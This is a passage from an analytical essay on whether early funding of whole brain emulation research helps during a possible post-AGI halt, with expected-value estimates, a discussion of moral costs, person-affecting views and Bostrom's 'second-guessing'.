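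Eth is more favourable. He would speed up emulation as long as this didn't make brain-like AI more likely to come first, but nobody has shown how to meet that condition.

The forum article that calls emulation research net harmful takes the opposite view, though its author doesn't object equally to all neuroscience. The author thinks ordinary research is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, while an emulation project would aim directly at the missing pieces. The author also doesn't accept that careful people should do the work because careless people otherwise will, since AI companies can use a careful team's discoveries too, and a determined team might get surprisingly far without finishing. The author is more open to mapping the brain's wiring, which needn't reveal how the brain learns.

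Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field, now puts more weight on science and medicine than on AI risk. In his essay for Asimov Press, he compares brain emulations to earlier tools of discovery such as the pipette. Researchers could try some experiments on a model before living subjects, which might save money in mental health research. They could also study how neural firing gives rise to personality and perhaps consciousness, or look for computational methods that engineers could use elsewhere.

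These benefits don't require emulations to arrive before AI, and some could come from emulating flies and mice. They are a good reason to fund the research as science. But the medical benefits may also be a long way off, because most current models leave out neuromodulators, and a model without them would be poorly suited to testing a drug for depression.

### What a head start would be worth

The 2026 forum memo on emulation and the AI transition tries to calculate what an early investment would achieve. It assumes that emulations can affect the arrival of superintelligence only if the world halts AI development after AGI and someone builds them during the halt. Without a halt, superintelligence arrives first. If the halt is permanent, emulations arrive eventually and there is little need to hurry. Early research therefore makes a difference only if, without it, the halt would collapse shortly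 before emulations were ready.

Suppose the halt collapses at a constant rate of $h$ per month and building an emulation takes $T$ months. The chance that the halt lasts that long is $e^{-hT}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. If earlier research shortens the work by $\Delta$ months, it rescues the plan whenever the halt lasts $T-\Delta$ months but not $T$. The chance of that is

$$e^{-h(T-\Delta)} - e^{-hT} \approx h\Delta\, e^{-hT}.$$

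The approximation works when $\Delta$ is small. A very stable halt is unlikely to collapse in the few days that matter, while a very unstable one has probably collapsed already. To find the most favourable case, set the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero:

$$\Delta e^{-hT}(1-hT) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad h = \frac{1}{T}.$$

Early research is therefore most valuable when the halt lasts, on average, exactly as long as the work takes. With $T = 12$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, the benefit is at most

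$$\frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If the rate of collapse is instead 1 per cent a month, the benefit falls to about 0.27 per cent, and at 50 per cent a month, to about 0.04 per cent. Since nobody can expect the halt to be the ideal length, the memo uses 0.3 per cent.

The author estimates that investing $100 million would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. The estimate comes from guessing how much the whole field's work before AGI would shorten the work afterwards, then crediting the investment with its share.

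| Years until AGI | Expected spending on emulation before then | Share paid for by an extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30 per cent | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15 per cent | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 per cent | 3 | 0.1 |

A longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of the total. The time saved is never more than about nine days.

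To get the expected benefit of $100 million, the author multiplies the memo's 1 per cent chance of a halt in which emulations are useful, the ten-point cut in existential risk if they arrive in time, and the 0.3 per cent:

$$0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.003 = 0.000003,$$

or about one chance in 330,000 of preventing a catastrophe. Spending only $10 million would achieve half as much for a tenth of the money, so the author thinks it might be worthwhile. Spending $1 billion would achieve less than twice as much for ten times the money, which looks like poor value.

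If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the investment's one in 330,000 chance of preventing it would save about 24,000 lives on average, at roughly $4,000 each. Many governments pay far more than that to save a life.

This leaves out the harm from bringing AI forward. By the memo's own central estimate, the same $100 million would make AI arrive about 0.8 days, or 0.0021 years, sooner. The author calls this negligible, but so is the benefit. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then add

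$$0.0021 \times 0.01 = 0.000021$$

to the risk, seven times as much as the investment takes away. The investment breaks even only if a year of preparation is worth no more than about 0.14 percentage points. People who want a halt usually think extra time is worth much more than that. On these figures, the people most likely to want emulations during a halt have good reason not to fund them beforehand.

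Both estimates are very rough. If neuroscience contributes nothing to AI, which the author considers most likely, the investment does a little good, but so little that even a slight chance of spillover into AI could outweigh it.

### Whether a halt is likely

The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are weak evidence that the whole world will halt AI development. They show that a developer will sometimes stop its own work when its models behave dangerously, but that developer can restart training when it chooses. A halt long enough for emulation would have to last at least a year and bind the developer's rivals too.

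A July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, is closer to what emulation would need. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. AI companies would disclose nearly everything except their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that outsiders could check their safety work. Thomas Larsen, one of the proposal's six authors, wants the development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

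Companies in several countries would go on building more capable systems during this slowdown, but it could still leave time for emulation. If AGI arrived in 2032 and the first emulation followed one to five years later, emulations would exist by 2037 at the latest, three years before superintelligence. But if the slowdown also delayed AGI until the late 2030s, there would be little time between AGI and superintelligence. Without an AGI's help, emulation would not arrive by 2040 even on Schons's optimistic schedule.

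A longer slowdown wouldn't make early research much more valuable. Suppose the agreement lasts ten years on average and building an emulation takes three. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.3}{120} \times e^{-36/120} \approx 0.19\%,$$

which is close to the 0.3 per cent that the memo's author assumed. The proposal matters more for the 1 per cent chance that the world stops and emulations turn out to be useful. If that chance were 10 per cent, $100 million would buy one chance in 33,000 of preventing a catastrophe, and the investment would break even when a year of preparation was worth about 1.4 percentage points.

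Ten per cent seems too high. The obstacles Axios lists include a gridlocked Congress, a Trump administration that has only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China, and those who made the proposal know they may be ignored. The 1 per cent also depends on whether emulated people could do something during the halt that living people and AI systems couldn't do more cheaply. Even if the chance of a halt were 20 per cent and the chance that emulations would add something important were 10 per cent, the combined chance would be only 2 per cent.

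In the model, the plan also succeeds even if the halt ends the day after the emulations are ready. If the emulations needed another year to do useful work, the maximum benefit would fall from 0.9 per cent to about 0.46 per cent.

### How much early research would survive

The memo predicts that little of today's research will matter after AGI, because AI systems would soon redo most of the intellectual work. It also suggests that the slowest step would be finding out how neurons behave and change, which people can't do much about in advance.

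Equipment is different, because an AGI couldn't produce thousands of microscopes just by thinking. $100 million would buy 500 microscopes at about $200,000 each. If a later project already had 16,000, the extra 500 would shorten a one-year scan by about 11 days, slightly more than the memo's estimate of nine. This is only a rough check, because the microscopes might wear out before anyone needed them.

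A working mouse emulation would save much more time. On the slower schedule of 21 months after AGI, testing the methods on mice takes six months. If researchers had already finished those tests, the work would take only 15 months. For a halt that lasts 21 months on average, the benefit would be

$$e^{-15/21} - e^{-21/21} \approx 12\%.$$

With the memo's other assumptions, this would reduce existential risk by about 0.012 percentage points. But Schons expects a mouse emulation to cost $1 billion, and by the memo's spillover formula, spending that much would also bring AI forward by about eight days. If a year of preparation reduces the risk by one percentage point, losing that time would add about 0.021 percentage points, so the project would still do more harm than good.

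The real spillover would probably be worse, because a mouse emulation would need working update rules to pass long-term tests. Schons also doesn't expect a convincing mouse emulation before the 2030s, by which time AGI may already exist.

The part of emulation research that would save the most time is therefore the part most likely to speed up AI. Better microscopes and wiring maps would save less time, but they are safer to fund, and their scientific value doesn't depend on a halt.

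### Later uses and moral costs

The memo deliberately leaves out what emulations might do after superintelligence arrives. For example, they might take part in a "long reflection", a period in which humanity decides what it wants from the future before doing anything irreversible. This use could be important, but it gives little reason to hurry, because people can build emulations later with AI's help if the arrival of AI goes well, and the long reflection may never happen if it goes badly.

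Emulations could help earlier by showing AI developers what people value. According to the memo, developers probably would not need them. Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview people without subjecting them to a fatal brain scan.

Bostrom describes Paul Christiano's idea for using a brain in this way without running an emulation. An AI's goal would be whatever a particular person would choose after thinking with unlimited computing power. Defining that goal would require an exact mathematical description of her brain. Christiano suggests collecting gigabytes of data on how she responds to different inputs, then defining her brain as the simplest mathematical model that explains all the data. Nobody would need to find that model, because the AI could estimate the choice it would produce.

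Bostrom considers the idea half-baked, and it could easily fail if the simplest model wasn't really the person being modeled. He also argues that a superintelligence would probably understand human values quite well, but that making it care about them would be harder. An emulated person in a laboratory would not solve that problem.

The memo also doesn't address whether emulations would have moral status. If they can suffer, faster research could lead laboratories to experiment on them before anyone has agreed how to treat them. A research race would make it harder to be patient, as Bradley and Saad recommend, and to enforce the principle that Sandberg proposes for emulated animals.

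Moral restraint also has risks. Bostrom points out that it could slow experiments on an emulation's motives in particular, so that researchers learn to make emulations much more intelligent before they learn to test or adjust what the emulations want. It could also give the lead to teams with fewer scruples. Other things being equal, he therefore prefers a route that doesn't need many experiments on digital people.

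He doesn't think this settles the matter, because people might mistreat designed AI without noticing. An emulated woman who begged her employer to stop an experiment would be easier to recognise as a possible victim than a program with an entirely unfamiliar mind. Slowing emulation down would prevent some harm to digital minds, but it might not reduce the total harm if designed AI systems can suffer too.

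### The interests of people alive now

People who care only about those already alive have more reason to want fast progress, since advanced technology might save many who would otherwise die before it arrives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If a superintelligence could end nearly all of those deaths, such a person could accept up to 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get it a year sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to thousands of future generations would accept hardly any extra risk.

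In *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace accepts that this view probably favours speeding up many technologies now, but she argues that it does so less as people's prospects improve. Once society has a modest chance of greatly extending life, the people alive have much more to lose. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years loses 0.4 years on average from an extra 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If she has a 30 per cent chance of living another 1,000 years, her life expectancy is

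$$0.3 \times 1{,}000 + 0.7 \times 40 = 328 \text{ years,}$$

and the same risk costs her about 3.3 years. She could probably live through a ten-year delay that made the technology safer. An 85-year-old probably couldn't, so even people who care only about themselves may disagree about how fast to go.

None of this is a strong reason to speed up emulation in particular. About 1.5 million people die in nine days, but by the memo's estimate all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. Emulation also saves people only if a copy counts as the same person, which many of them would doubt. Anyone who mainly wants to save people now alive would probably do better to fund medicine.

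### Funding a danger to provoke a response

Someone might support developing a dangerous technology because alarming people early would give them more time to prepare. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning "second-guessing". Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, quotes a version that Bostrom borrowed from Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. In this version, the technology is very dangerous and will take a long time to make safe. People won't begin to prepare until much of society takes the danger seriously, which will happen only once a large effort to build the technology is under way. An earlier effort will take longer because the tools are less advanced, so starting now gives people the most time to prepare.

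Suppose an emulation project would take 30 years if it started today and 15 years if it started in 20 years. If people begin to prepare when the project begins, starting today brings the first emulation forward by five years but doubles the preparation time from 15 years to 30. If people instead react only to a dramatic success five years before the first emulation, they have five years to prepare in either case, and starting today only brings the danger closer.

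The history of AI suggests that people can react very late. Researchers have been trying to build general AI for about 70 years, and the AI Futures Project still thinks governments are on course to have too little time to react.

The same reasoning could justify almost any reckless project, since its supporters can always hope that somebody else will respond wisely. Bostrom also warns that people who try to outwit one another this way waste a lot of effort and make it harder to know what others really think. He says that using such tactics without restraint "would kill candor". Häggström writes that it would be a nightmare if everyone said only what seemed strategically useful.

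Häggström had worked on projects that aimed at AGI, and his defence of doing so is simpler. He hoped to increase the share of AI researchers who care about controlling AI, both by being one and by persuading others, though he admits he might be deluding himself. This defence might work better for emulation, because one careful person can have more influence in a field of fewer than 500 people. But it is a reason for careful people to join the field, which doesn't require the field to move faster.

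Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan to delay superintelligence, also prefers to be direct. He told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would help, even to people who probably won't listen. A funder who thinks emulation research is too dangerous to speed up should likewise say so, rather than pay for it in the hope of frightening governments into action.
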